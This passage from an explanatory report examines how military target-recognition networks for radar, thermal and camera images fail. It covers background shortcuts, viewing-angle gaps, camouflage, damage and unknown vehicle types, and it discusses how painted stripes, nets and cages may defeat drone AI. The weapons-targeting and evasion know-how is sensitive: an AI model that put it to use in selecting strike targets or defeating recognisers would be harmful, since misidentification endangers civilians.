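where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what i adds to a given set of parts, and the first is the share of all orders in which exactly those parts come before it.

With two parts, a vehicle V and a background B, there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

φ(B) = ½ [ v(B) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(V, B) − v(V) ]

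In Shaya's MSTAR figures, the background alone raises the score from 10, the level of guessing, to 74.9, while adding the background to the vehicle raises it from 98.5 to 99.1. Averaging these two gains credits the background with about 33 of the 89 points above guessing and the vehicle with the other 56. The standard ATRNet-STAR test gives almost the same split, with 32 points for the background and 56 for the vehicle.

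For the new scenes, the background's credit is ½(6.9 − 2.5) + ½(22.8 − 30.8), or about −2 points, and the vehicle's is 22. Negative credit means that a part lowers the score on average.

Each of Shaya's figures comes from a separately trained network, so this calculation is an illustration and doesn't measure any one network. It divides up the information that this type of network can extract from the images. The "vehicle" here also includes the ground inside the square.

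Li and colleagues did measure individual networks. For v(S) they used a trained network's score for the correct class, before its conversion into a probability, and replaced the hidden parts with faint random noise. (Such noise is as unlike the training images as Belloni's black patches, so the same objection applies.) Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four of them it received more than the vehicle did. ConvNeXt-Tiny, which had the highest test accuracy of the eight, also depended most on clutter by this measure.

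One cue is how brightly the vehicle stands out from the surrounding clutter. Li and colleagues compared the average brightness of the two and found ratios from about 9 decibels for the BTR-70 to about 17 for the anti-aircraft gun. For every type, the ratio in the test images was within 0.7 decibels of that in the training images, so this ratio alone narrows down the vehicle's type considerably.

Li and colleagues then rescaled the clutter at random, so that the ratio no longer depended on the vehicle type, and trained the networks again. In the smallest network, clutter's share of the credit fell from 36% to 7%. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has about 90 times as many parameters, it fell only from 50% to 45%. They conclude that larger networks can also memorise the clutter's texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

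File conversion can affect brightness too. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, examined the JPEG copies of MSTAR that many researchers use when they cannot easily reach the official site. In some of these copies, the ground around one armoured vehicle is much brighter than the ground around the howitzer. A network trained on the copies scored 97.2%, but only 65.3% on test images that the group made from the raw data with balanced contrast. That drop overstates how much the network relied on brightness, because the change of contrast was also new to it. A network trained on balanced images scored 88.5%, and the gap of about 9 points between that and 97.2% is a better estimate of how much the brightness cue raised the score.

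### Does training on more radar images help?

ConvNeXt-Small was first trained on photographs. A network first trained on many radar images might be better at recognising how a vehicle appears on radar and rely less on the grass. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and later adapted to particular tasks. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and having the model fill them in.

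SARATR-X and ConvNeXt-Small both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR chips, and SARATR-X was half a percentage point better on the standard ATRNet-STAR test. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, while ConvNeXt-Small scored 73.3% and 63.3%. SARATR-X was ahead in every training run. Shaya's suggested explanation, which he has not tested, is that filling in hidden patches teaches a model a lot about the texture of terrain, because terrain makes up most of a radar image.

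He concludes that SARATR-X relies more on the background. The result shows only that the model can extract more information from the background when it is given nothing else. To test whether it also relies more on the background when the vehicle is visible, someone would have to swap the clutter around the vehicle, as Peng and colleagues did. The comparison covers one foundation model and one way of adapting it, with chips enlarged to fit the model's input.

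SARATR-X also did poorly on the new scenes. It scored 16.8% on whole chips and 26.1% on the vehicle square, below ConvNeXt-Small both times. That ranking is not reliable, because Liu and colleagues used a different training recipe and found SARATR-X slightly ahead, at 19.5% against 16.5%. Its accuracy was low with both recipes.

### Methods against background bias

Cutting out the target is the most direct remedy. Heiligers and Huizing trained and tested a network on images with everything outside the vehicle's outline removed, and it scored 97.2%, so on MSTAR the vehicle alone is enough. But the method requires an accurate outline of every vehicle in the field. The public MSTAR outlines come from three-dimensional computer models of the vehicles, and choosing the right model requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Shaya's square needs only a rough box, which a detector can supply,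 and it brought the 8-point gain in new scenes.

Swapping the clutter around vehicles during training is meant to stop a network from associating each vehicle with its background. Geng and colleagues cut clutter chips from MSTAR's wider scenes, which include roads, trees, small buildings and car parks, and pasted the vehicles on to them. They used different clutter for training and testing, so that a network could not succeed by memorising the new backgrounds. Networks trained on the original images did markedly worse on the altered test images, with accuracy of 50% to 60% according to Shaya's summary, while networks trained with varied clutter performed well.

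Peng and colleagues used contrastive training. They copied each training chip, keeping the vehicle and shadow but replacing the ground with blank space or random noise. They trained the network to label both versions correctly and penalised differences between its internal features for the two, giving the most weight to the features that differed most. Features that respond to the ground change when the ground is replaced, so the penalty pushes the network to stop using them.

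When Peng and colleagues then swapped in real clutter, which these networks had not seen in training, none of the six lost more than 5 points, compared with 48 to 73 before. Their scores on the ordinary test fell by at most 1.3 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the altered copies, since adding the feature penalty improved the result by only a little over 4 points.

The networks remained more sensitive to brightness. When Peng and colleagues made the original clutter 3 decibels brighter, three of the six still lost between 17 and 22 points. The swapped-clutter test is also easier than a real change of scene, because the pasted vehicle keeps every echo it had on its original patch of grass. A real vehicle moved to a factory yard would reflect differently and might be half hidden by a wall.

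Dong and colleagues draw on the statistics of cause and effect. They treat the background as a confounder, a factor that distorts the apparent link between the vehicle and its label, and add a second network meant to strengthen the vehicle's features and weaken the rest. Accuracy on the standard MSTAR test rose by 0.9 to 5.8 points, depending on the network. It also rose by about 2 points at a steeper viewing angle and by about 3 on unfamiliar versions of the T-72 tank.

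These gains do not show that the background bias has gone. The second network's training does not specify which features belong to the vehicle, so the network learns to favour any that improve the labels, which on MSTAR include features of the clutter. Dong and colleagues did not test their networks with changed backgrounds, so their method may have reduced the bias, left it unchanged or strengthened it.

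Contrastive training has the best evidence of these remedies, but all of it comes from MSTAR images with pasted backgrounds. Only Shaya's crop has been tested on a real change of scene, and the network still misidentified more than two-thirds of the vehicles. Shaya recommends that researchers publish background-only and vehicle-only scores next to every benchmark result, which takes two extra training runs.

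### Cameras and thermal images

These measurements all come from radar, so they don't establish whether military collections of photographs or thermal images leak in the same way. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the sensor. Belloni and colleagues cite a well-known case from ordinary photography, in which a network told wolves from huskies by whether the picture showed snow or grass. A camera dataset filmed on one range, with each vehicle in its usual place, would also let a network identify vehicles by their surroundings. Simulated images can add other cues through the way the software draws them.

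The most famous example of a network learning a shortcut is a poorly documented story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks among trees, and it seemed to work perfectly until someone realised that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days. The story usually circulates without a named project, a date or a report that anyone could check, and its details vary. It is useful for explaining what a shortcut is, but not as evidence that a network learned one.

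Maven may have performed poorly in the Philippines partly because it had learned to rely on the background, which changed from dusty ground in the earlier footage to green vegetation. Different vehicles and buildings, or targets half hidden under trees, could equally explain the results. The developers could test for reliance on the background with the drone footage they already have. Each training image has a box around every object, so they could blank out the boxed objects, train the network on what is left and measure how often it still correctly identifies the missing objects.

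## What happens when the sensor sees targets from a new angle or distance?

Even a recogniser that ignores the background can fail when the aircraft flies higher or stays further away, because the image of the vehicle itself changes. Air defences, cloud and terrain can limit how close crews come to a target and how steeply they look down at it, while the training images may come from only a few planned flights.

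### How the angle changes a radar image

Radar works out where an echo came from by how long it took to return. The top of a vehicle is slightly closer to the aircraft than its base, so its echo arrives early. This causes the lean towards the radar, which engineers call layover. Behind the vehicle, where the pulse cannot reach the ground, the image has a shadow. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h seen at depression angle β casts a shadow of length h / tan β, and its top shifts by h × tan β. For a vehicle two metres high, this gives:

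| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 30° | 3.5 m | 1.2 m |
| 45° | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 60° | 1.2 m | 3.5 m |

The bright points move as well, because different plates face the radar at a steeper angle.

Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of change on ATRNet-STAR. Current networks still performed well when the radar band or polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) changed. Large changes of angle reduced performance more, and the group found no good remedy.

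### Pixels on the target

A camera near the ground captures a tank's wheels, hull side and gun, while one directly overhead captures the turret roof and engine deck. If a recogniser was trained on one view, few of the surfaces it learned may be visible in the other. Greater distance causes a different problem because the vehicle covers fewer pixels.

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail people need for each task. He expressed it in cycles, where one cycle is a dark bar and a light bar that the observer can just tell apart. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give his thresholds. Half of observers succeed at detection with 1 cycle across the target, at recognition with 4 and at identification with 6.4. A later formula turns these thresholds into probabilities. If N is the number of cycles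 across the target, N50 is the threshold for the task and r = N / N50, then

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7r

Take a tank 2.4 metres high and a camera whose pixels each cover 10 centimetres at a range of one kilometre. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so the best case is:

| | 1 km | 4 km |
|---|---|---|
| Height in pixels | 24 | 6 |
| Cycles | 12 | 3 |
| Detection | over 99% | over 99% |
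| Recognition | over 99% | 28% |
| Identification | 93% | 9% |

At four kilometres, observers would almost always notice that something was there and would rarely know which tank it was.

These thresholds are averages for people, and a network may need more or less detail. They also shift with contrast, clutter and viewing angle. Some angles give both people and software less information. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which correct identification of the same aircraft varied by as much as 60% with the angle.

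### Trained at one range, tested at another

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on thermal video of four vehicles, including a T-72 tank, an SUV and a pickup. The US Army had filmed them driving in circles in the desert, so the camera saw every side. The training images came from ranges of 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres. The detector's mAP50, a detection accuracy score out of 100, was 99.6 on other images from those ranges. At 3.0 kilometres it fell to 37.7, with 62.2 for the tank and 16.3 for the pickup. At that range the detector found 44% of the vehicles, and about half of the boxes it drew were wrong.

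Lost detail probably explains little of this. A vehicle at 3.0 kilometres looks only a sixth smaller than one at 2.5. On Johnson's curve, observers who identified 99% of targets at the shorter range would still identify about 97% at the longer one. The detector had also been trained on vehicles that small, because Safdar and colleagues randomly enlarged or shrank the training images by up to 30%.

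The background is a more likely cause. The collection has one video for each combination of vehicle, range and time of day, so the test images at the shorter ranges came from the same videos as the training images, while those at 3.0 kilometres came from new ones. The score of 99.6 may be partly due to near-identical frames and familiar desert. Safdar and colleagues list changed clutter among the probable reasons for the fall. The cameras were also poor by current standards. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) dates the footage to 2006 and leaves out ranges beyond two kilometres because the resolution of the vehicles is so low.

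Much newer models also do worse from higher up. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSLiveBench-UAV*, tested general-purpose and specialised AI models on drone photographs of civilian vehicles. Of 12 models compared by height, ten scored lower at 80 to 120 metres than below 40 metres. All 12 scored lower when the camera pointed straight down than when it pointed down at 30°. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, the best of them overall, lost 15.8 points between the lowest and highest height bands and 11.8 points between the two camera angles.

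These figures average eight tasks, including judging the weather and working out where the camera was, so they do not measure recognition alone. On naming a car's make and model, GPT-6-Astra scored 14 out of 100 on single images and 26 when its answers for all the views of a car were combined by a vote. The scoring required an exact match with the listed name, which lowers both scores, and the second score counts cars instead of images, which may explain part of the difference. Still, when a drone has time, looking again from another side is an obvious thing to try.

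Raising the sensor can remove most of the detail from very small targets. In the landmine trials reported in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025), the average detection score fell from 65.1% with the sensor at 5 metres to 25.4% at 20 metres, where a mine covers a sixteenth as many pixels. At 10 metres, the score was 17.3% for anti-personnel mines and 72.3% for the larger plastic anti-tank mines.

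### What an angle gap costs

Range and background changed together in the thermal test. Shaya ran a better-controlled experiment on depression angle, using the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR, which the radar recorded at 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. He trained networks on each of the 14 combinations of angles that left out at least one, then tested each network at the angles missing from its training set. Every training set had 230 chips per class, divided equally among its angles, so sets with more angles did not contain more data. He averaged each result over three training runs.

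Average accuracy fell from 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away to 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Guessing would give 2.5%. In the usual MSTAR test, the training and test angles differ by only 2°.

The results for networks trained at a single angle show where performance drops. Figures in brackets are for held-out chips from the training angle.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
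|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

Accuracy clearly falls as the gap between training and test angles widens, but the size of the drop varies more than Shaya's conclusion suggests. Shaya concludes that the gap largely determines accuracy, with a loss of 15 to 20 points for every 15°. Across all 14 sets, however, accuracy at a 15° gap ranged from 37% to 73%. The averages also mix the effect of the gap with the difficulty of particular angles, because the widest gaps always involve 15° or 60°, the two ends of the range. Comparing results at a single test angle avoids this problem. As the training angle moves away, accuracy falls from 41.6% to 30.0% to 22.4% at 60° and from 58.5% to 47.4% to 29.7% at 15°, a loss of between 8 and 18 points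 at each step.

Recognition is hardest to extend to steep viewing angles. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that this is because shadows, layover and the main reflectors all change fastest at those angles. On flat ground, layover does change fastest at steep angles, but shadow length changes fastest at shallow ones.

The table also shows that, for every pair of angles, training at the steeper one and testing at the shallower one worked better than the reverse, though for 30° and 45° the difference was less than a point. This may be partly because images at 60° are harder to classify, even for a network trained on them.

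Grolleau, Chaouch and colleagues (2026), in *MOO*, found a similar asymmetry with cameras. They rendered 1,000 cows from 128 viewpoints each, with no background and at a fixed distance, and trained models to match individual animals by their coats. Models trained on high camera positions did better at low ones than models trained on low positions did at high ones. Cows look very different from tanks, and optical images do not have layover, so the causes may differ. But the change in view for the Air Force recogniser that Simpson described was in the harder direction, from oblique to almost overhead.

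### Does it help to train at more angles?

At a 15° gap, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. Shaya concludes that more training angles do not help when the amount of data is fixed. An extra angle can hurt, because it takes chips away from a more useful angle. Tested at 45°, a network trained only at 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained at both 15° and 30° scored 63.9%.

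However, this comparison holds the gap constant, and adding a training angle helps mainly by making gaps smaller. If all four angles are equally likely, average accuracy is about 57% for networks trained at one angle, 67% for two and 70% for three, with the same total number of chips. These averages combine validation accuracy at the training angles with results at unseen angles.

Developers who know the angle of the coming missions should therefore collect as many images as possible at that angle, and otherwise spread the same number of images over several angles. The trade-off might disappear with more images, but Shaya did not test this.

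### Gaps in the library

A military's library of labelled vehicle images usually covers most types at a given angle but has nothing for a few. An army can photograph its own trucks from any angle, but it may have images of an enemy vehicle from only one satellite pass.

Shaya imitated this by training networks on chips from two angles and testing them at the second. In training, ten of the 40 classes had all 230 of their chips at the first angle, and the other 30 had 115 at each. He rotated the groups so that every class went without second-angle training chips once.

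| Trained → tested | Missing classes, when no class has chips at the test angle | Missing classes, when the other 30 do | The other 30 classes | Missing vehicles given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

At a 45° gap, adding training images of some vehicles at the test angle cut accuracy on the vehicles without such images from 22.4% to 9.0%. When the network misidentified one of those vehicles, it chose a class that had images at the test angle 98% of the time. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other classes, that share would have been 77%.

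Shaya's explanation is that the angle itself becomes a cue. In the training data, every image with short shadows and strong layover belongs to one of 30 classes, so a network can learn to rule out the other ten whenever an image has these features. This is the same kind of shortcut as identifying an MSTAR vehicle by the patch of grass under it. Correcting for how common each class is in the field can't fix the problem, because the correction divides by the class's frequency in training, which is zero for those ten classes at this angle.

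Removing the other vehicles' images at 60° would lower average accuracy over all 40 classes from about 54% to 22%. But keeping them makes the system less accurate on the vehicles that have no images there, and in war those may well be the ones that matter most. A user would not see this problem in the average or in tests on familiar vehicles, which the system recognizes quite well.

Shaya describes these mistakes as confident identifications, but his results give only labels, without confidence scores. The wrong class may have scored far above the others or only slightly above them. Simpson reported high confidence after a change of angle, but for a different recogniser and sensor.

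### Sending unfamiliar angles to an analyst

The system normally records the angle at which it collects an image. Shaya therefore proposes computing, for each candidate class, the gap between that angle and the nearest angle in the library, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule does not require a better network or rely on the recogniser's confidence, but he has not tested it.

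The rule's value depends on which classes count as candidates. Suppose a vehicle appears at 60°, an angle that the library doesn't cover for it, and the network labels it as a vehicle that the library does cover at 60°. If the rule checks only the class the network chose, the gap is zero and the rule misses the mistake. If it checks all 40 classes, it finds ten with a large gap and sends every image taken at 60° to the analyst, including the many that the network labels correctly. Checking only a shortlist of the network's highest-scoring classes can also miss the mistake, because the partial library may have lowered the right class's score enough to keep it off that list.

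The threshold is also hard to set. A limit of 20° would accept both a network trained at 30° and used at 45°, which scored 71.0%, and one trained at 45° and used at 60°, which scored 41.6%. The recorded depression angle also assumes level ground, so the radar sees a vehicle parked on a 15° slope facing it at an angle 15° steeper than recorded. The system would need a terrain map to correct for this, and a fully automatic system has no analyst to consult.

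Other researchers try to make the recogniser work at new angles. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) proposes feeding the depression angle into the network along with the image. This might help with a complete library, but with a partial one it could make the harmful cue even easier to learn. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (2026) fills the gaps with generated radar images at unmeasured angles and reports better classification there.

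Knowing which angles the image library lacks is probably more useful before a flight than after it. Planners know which vehicles they are looking for and which angles the library has for each. Where the threat allows, they can choose a flight path that matches those angles. If no such path is available, they know in advance which vehicle identifications to distrust and how many images analysts may have to check.

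## Can a recogniser identify vehicles that are modified, damaged or new to it?

Matching the flight path to the image library helps only if the vehicle still looks like its library images. Armies refit vehicles between wars and weld extra parts onto them during wars, and fire damages some of them. An enemy can also field a type of vehicle that the other side has never photographed.

| | Camera | Thermal | Radar |
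|---|---|---|---|
| Different production version | Skirts, sights and storage boxes change. Hull, wheels and gun mostly stay the same. | Engine and exhaust usually stay in the same place. | A few bright points appear or vanish. Most stay. |
| Field fittings | Cages, logs and nets break up the outline. Wheels or tracks often still show. | Coverings hide warm surfaces, but the exhaust may still show. | Metal cages add echoes and mask those behind them. Plain cloth netting does much less. |
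| Battle damage | The turret may be gone and the paint burnt. The lower hull often keeps its shape. | A burning vehicle is hot all over. An old wreck has no engine heat. | Torn metal reflects in new directions, and a lost turret shortens the shadow. |

These entries follow from how the sensors work, and researchers have measured only some of them. A vehicle type absent from training is a different problem, because nothing about the vehicle has changed. The recogniser can respond only to features the new vehicle shares with known ones.

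### Other versions of a known vehicle

MSTAR contains images of three T-72 tanks and three BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that vehicles of the same type differ slightly in their equipment, such as their side skirts. Researchers can therefore test whether a recogniser trained on one T-72 can identify another.

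Early results were encouraging. Bhanu and Jones (1999), in *Recognizing MSTAR target variants and articulations*, recorded the position and strength of the bright points on vehicles in their standard configuration, then looked for the same points on vehicles with different fittings or a turned turret. The points typically stayed within one pixel of their original position and about 10% of their original strength, and the software could identify the altered vehicles from models of the standard ones.

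In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017) trained neural networks on one T-72, one BMP-2 and eight other vehicle types. They then tested the networks on those vehicles and on the T-72s and BMP-2s left out of training.

| Network | Vehicles seen in training | Unseen T-72s and BMP-2s |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 90.5% | 84.1% |
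| Their baseline | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Their best network | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The best network had also learned to give similar scores to images of one type and clearly different scores to images of different types.

The comparison makes unfamiliar vehicles look easier to recognise than they are. The middle column averages ten types, some of them difficult, while the right-hand column covers only two. One of the other networks did better on unseen vehicles (92.6%) than on seen ones (92.2%), because it recognised a howitzer, one of the seen types, only 62% of the time. Judging by its results for each type, it scored about 98% on the familiar T-72 and BMP-2, so its accuracy fell by roughly 6 points on other examples of the same two types.

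That loss is still modest, but a side skirt changes a vehicle only slightly. The radar and viewing angle also stayed almost the same, and familiar clutter may have helped the recogniser. SAMPLE, a smaller collection that pairs measured and simulated radar images, contains no variants, so a high score on it does not show that a recogniser can cope with them.

### Logs, cages, shells and nets

The war in Ukraine has produced much larger changes. Early in the war, Russian crews loaded trucks with logs as makeshift armour (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). Both armies later added cages, nets and rows of spikes to their vehicles, mainly to stop drones from reaching the armour.

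The first "turtle tanks", Russian tanks under a metal shell that hides most of the hull and turret, appeared in April 2024. Crews later added jamming equipment. According to the Lowy Institute's *The truth about Russia's turtle tanks*, the design was changing so fast that a new version might appear before Ukrainian engineers had finished examining a captured one. Training images can go out of date just as quickly. From the air, a turtle tank can look more like a metal shed than a tank, which leaves few visible features for a recogniser that relies on turrets and guns.

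The closest public experiment comes from the Dutch research institute TNO. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. They tested it on seven of those types, with and without camouflage. Their score is stricter than mAP50 because it averages results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%.

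| Test photographs | Score |
|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 |
| Foliage | 54.1 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 |

Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles remain easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was therefore identifying each vehicle's type. Six of the seven types have a hull, turret, barrel and tracks, so telling them apart depends on details that leaves and nets can hide.

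Multi-spectral camouflage is a covering meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. Stein and colleagues suggest that it harmed recognition less because it changes the surface texture but leaves the shape mostly intact. That is plausible, but they had photographs of only four vehicle types with this covering, and one was the Fennek, a wheeled scout car that is easier to tell from the tanks. The photographs also do not show how well the covering hides a vehicle from a thermal camera.

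The detector regained some of the lost accuracy without training on any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across a quarter of the training images raised its score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 62.6. Using an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto the vehicles instead raised it to 69.9. At least 13 of the 30 lost points therefore came from the detector's reliance on how uncovered vehicles look, not from the camouflage hiding detail it needed. Scores on uncamouflaged vehicles barely changed.

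The pattern of a covering can matter more than its area. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested CLIP models, which match images to written descriptions and can name a vehicle without further training. They drew grey shapes over photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. One model scored 81.0% on the untouched photographs. Its score fell by 21.6 points when six upright bars hid about 80% of the image, and by 60.2 points, to about 21%, when thin streaks imitating rain hid the same area.

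A likely reason is that gaps between bars leave whole parts visible, such as a wheel or a stretch of gun barrel, while streaks cut through every part. A fine net might then impair recognition more than a few logs that hide the same area, although van Woerden and colleagues did not test real nets or logs. In heatmaps from another of their models, streaks over only 20% of the image shifted some of the model's attention from the vehicle to the background.

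They also warn that adapting a model to military vehicles can make it less robust. Training only the final layer of one CLIP model raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. Under artificial snow, averaged over all amounts of covering, the adapted model kept only 36% of its clear-image accuracy, while the original kept 54%. But because the adapted model started from a higher accuracy, it was no worse than the original under the same snow, averaging about 32% compared with 30%.

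Tests on real combat footage are much smaller. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had a CLIP model sort 289 vehicle images from three public videos from Ukraine by function, such as truck or self-propelled artillery. It scored 81%, 45% and 88% on the three videos, and they link the differences to video quality. Blur, distance and fittings all vary in such footage, so the scores do not show how much a cage or net alone lowers performance.

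### Wrecks

Public tests on damaged vehicles are hard to find and may not exist. The best-documented failure is still from 2022, when Maven mixed up wrecked and intact tanks.

Identifying damaged vehicles is difficult partly because it is unclear what the recogniser should report. If a T-72 has lost its turret, the label "T-72" gives the correct type but is useless to someone choosing targets. Training a recogniser to give that label despite the damage could make it less useful, because it would keep proposing wrecks as targets. The recogniser needs a separate label for the vehicle's condition, and training images of both intact and destroyed vehicles.

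Heat can help operators judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. The American company Skydio has sent about a thousand of its drones to Ukraine, and operators can use the thermal camera on its X10D model in this way, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by the Washington think tank CSIS. But an intact tank that has stood overnight with its engine off can be as cold as a wreck, so a cold vehicle is not necessarily out of action.

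The images for a proper test may already exist. CSIS reports that people who watch Ukrainian drone video keep logs of destroyed vehicles, tank positions and artillery strikes. Those logs could supply labelled pictures of wrecks, and perhaps of the same vehicle before and after a strike.

### Why an eleventh vehicle gets one of ten labels

A closed-set recogniser with ten classes has to pick one of them because of how it computes its answer. It first turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. For each class k, it multiplies the features by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score s(k). It then converts the ten scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

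p(k) = e^s(k) / [ e^s(1) + e^s(2) + … + e^s(10) ]

The ten probabilities always add up to 1, and the recogniser reports the class with the largest.

Suppose a clear image of a T-72 scores 12 for "T-72" and 8 for each of the other nine classes. Softmax gives "T-72" a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9), or 86%. If a combine harvester scores only 2 for "truck" and −2 for each of the other nine classes, the probability of "truck" is also 86%. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the 86% doesn't show that the harvester matched every class poorly.

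Training does not stop a closed-set recogniser from giving unknown vehicles the labels of known ones. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei et al., 2022) explains that such a recogniser learns only the boundaries between known classes. An unknown vehicle always falls on one side or another, and it may fall far from any boundary, where the recogniser labels it with high confidence.

When a recogniser mislabels a vehicle, it sometimes chooses the label of a similar one. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), networks trained on simulated radar images labelled 20.4% of T-72 images as T-62, an older Soviet tank. Treating the two as a single class raised overall accuracy from about 88% to 92%. In such cases, a system could report "tank" without specifying the model.

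But a person may not see the resemblance in a network's closest match. The network of Wang and colleagues that performed poorly on the howitzer labelled it a truck in 10% of images, although the howitzer was one of its training classes. A network has no correct label for a vehicle absent from training. Shaya found a related effect with a partial library, where vehicles without images at the test angle were mostly identified as vehicles that had them.

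A recogniser can therefore mislabel an enemy vehicle as friendly or civilian. The 18 types that van Woerden and colleagues used include the Russian BTR-80 and the Finnish Patria, both wheeled troop carriers, but not Russia's newer Bumerang. The Bumerang is taller than the BTR-80 and in some ways looks more like the Patria. A recogniser limited to those 18 labels might well label it a Patria, which a NATO army would treat as friendly. Similarly, it could label a missile launcher on an ordinary lorry chassis a "truck". Mistakes in the other direction, such as labelling a tractor as a tank, are more dangerous for civilians.

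### Letting the recogniser answer "none of these"

Open-set recognition lets a recogniser label a vehicle as unknown. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines the task as choosing among K + 1 labels, where K is the number of known classes and the extra label covers everything absent from training. The system has to identify known vehicles correctly and reject the rest.

The simplest approach is to reject any image whose highest probability falls below a threshold. Wang and colleagues tried this after training networks on three MSTAR vehicles, the T-72, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The test had 588 images of those vehicles and 548 of a howitzer and a truck, which were not in the training data. With the threshold set to accept 90% of the images of known vehicles, the baseline also accepted 56.1% of the images of unknown ones. Their best network accepted 20.5%.

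How useful that is depends on how common unknown vehicles are. In the test, unknown vehicles made up about 37% of what the baseline accepted and 17% of what the best network accepted. If unknown vehicles outnumbered known ones by ten to one, as they might on a road full of civilian traffic, those shares would rise to 86% and 69%. The test also counted a known vehicle as accepted even if the recogniser gave it another known vehicle's name, so these figures leave out that kind of mistake.

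Safaei and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested a recogniser on visible and thermal images of eight civilian and military vehicles. They repeatedly chose five at random as known and treated the other three as unknown, so the system had to name one of the five or answer "unknown". A plain probability threshold gave 81.1% accuracy on visible images and 78.1% on thermal ones. Adding a yes-or-no check for each class raised both to about 86%.

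The extra check helped less at longer distances. On visible-light images, the system with the check scored 91.7% at one kilometre and 81.2% at three. As a vehicle gets smaller in the image, the details that would mark it as new disappear.

A recogniser has to tolerate an unfamiliar appearance to identify a modified vehicle, such as a T-72 under a cage, but treat it as a reason to reject a new tank. If both vehicles get a highest probability of 0.7, no single threshold can accept the T-72 and reject the new tank. Wang and colleagues tested unfamiliar T-72s and unknown types in separate experiments, and Safaei and colleagues did not alter their known vehicles, so neither study measures this conflict.

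### The striped trucks

Photographs that spread on social media around the start of June 2026 show Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in white stripes or swirls, including the wheels and tyres. The paint makes the trucks much easier for a person to see, so Newdick and the experts whom reporters consulted think it is meant to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones, which had begun to hunt trucks far behind the front.

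Several experts interviewed by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty expect the zebra stripes painted on Russian military trucks to have some effect on Ukrainian drone AI. *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, from Euromaidan Press, summarises the interviews. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy said that unfamiliar, high-contrast patterns may reduce detection if the training images contain nothing similar. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes the trucks out-of-distribution inputs, which means they no longer resemble the training data. His laboratory repeated the point in July in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026).

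These are predictions, and none of the three reports contains a measurement. A similar trick gives them slightly more support. From August 2023, Russian crews laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Newdick quotes her but gives no figures.

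The TNO camouflage results do not settle the question either. Paint, like multi-spectral camouflage, leaves the truck's shape unchanged, which suggests a small effect. But bold stripes also create strong false edges, which could hide the outline much as netting does. A direct test would be fairly cheap, since it needs only a truck, white paint and a drone.

The effect should also depend on the sensor. Newdick notes that it may not affect infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, where they mostly record the heat the truck emits. Ordinary paint should make almost no difference to radar.

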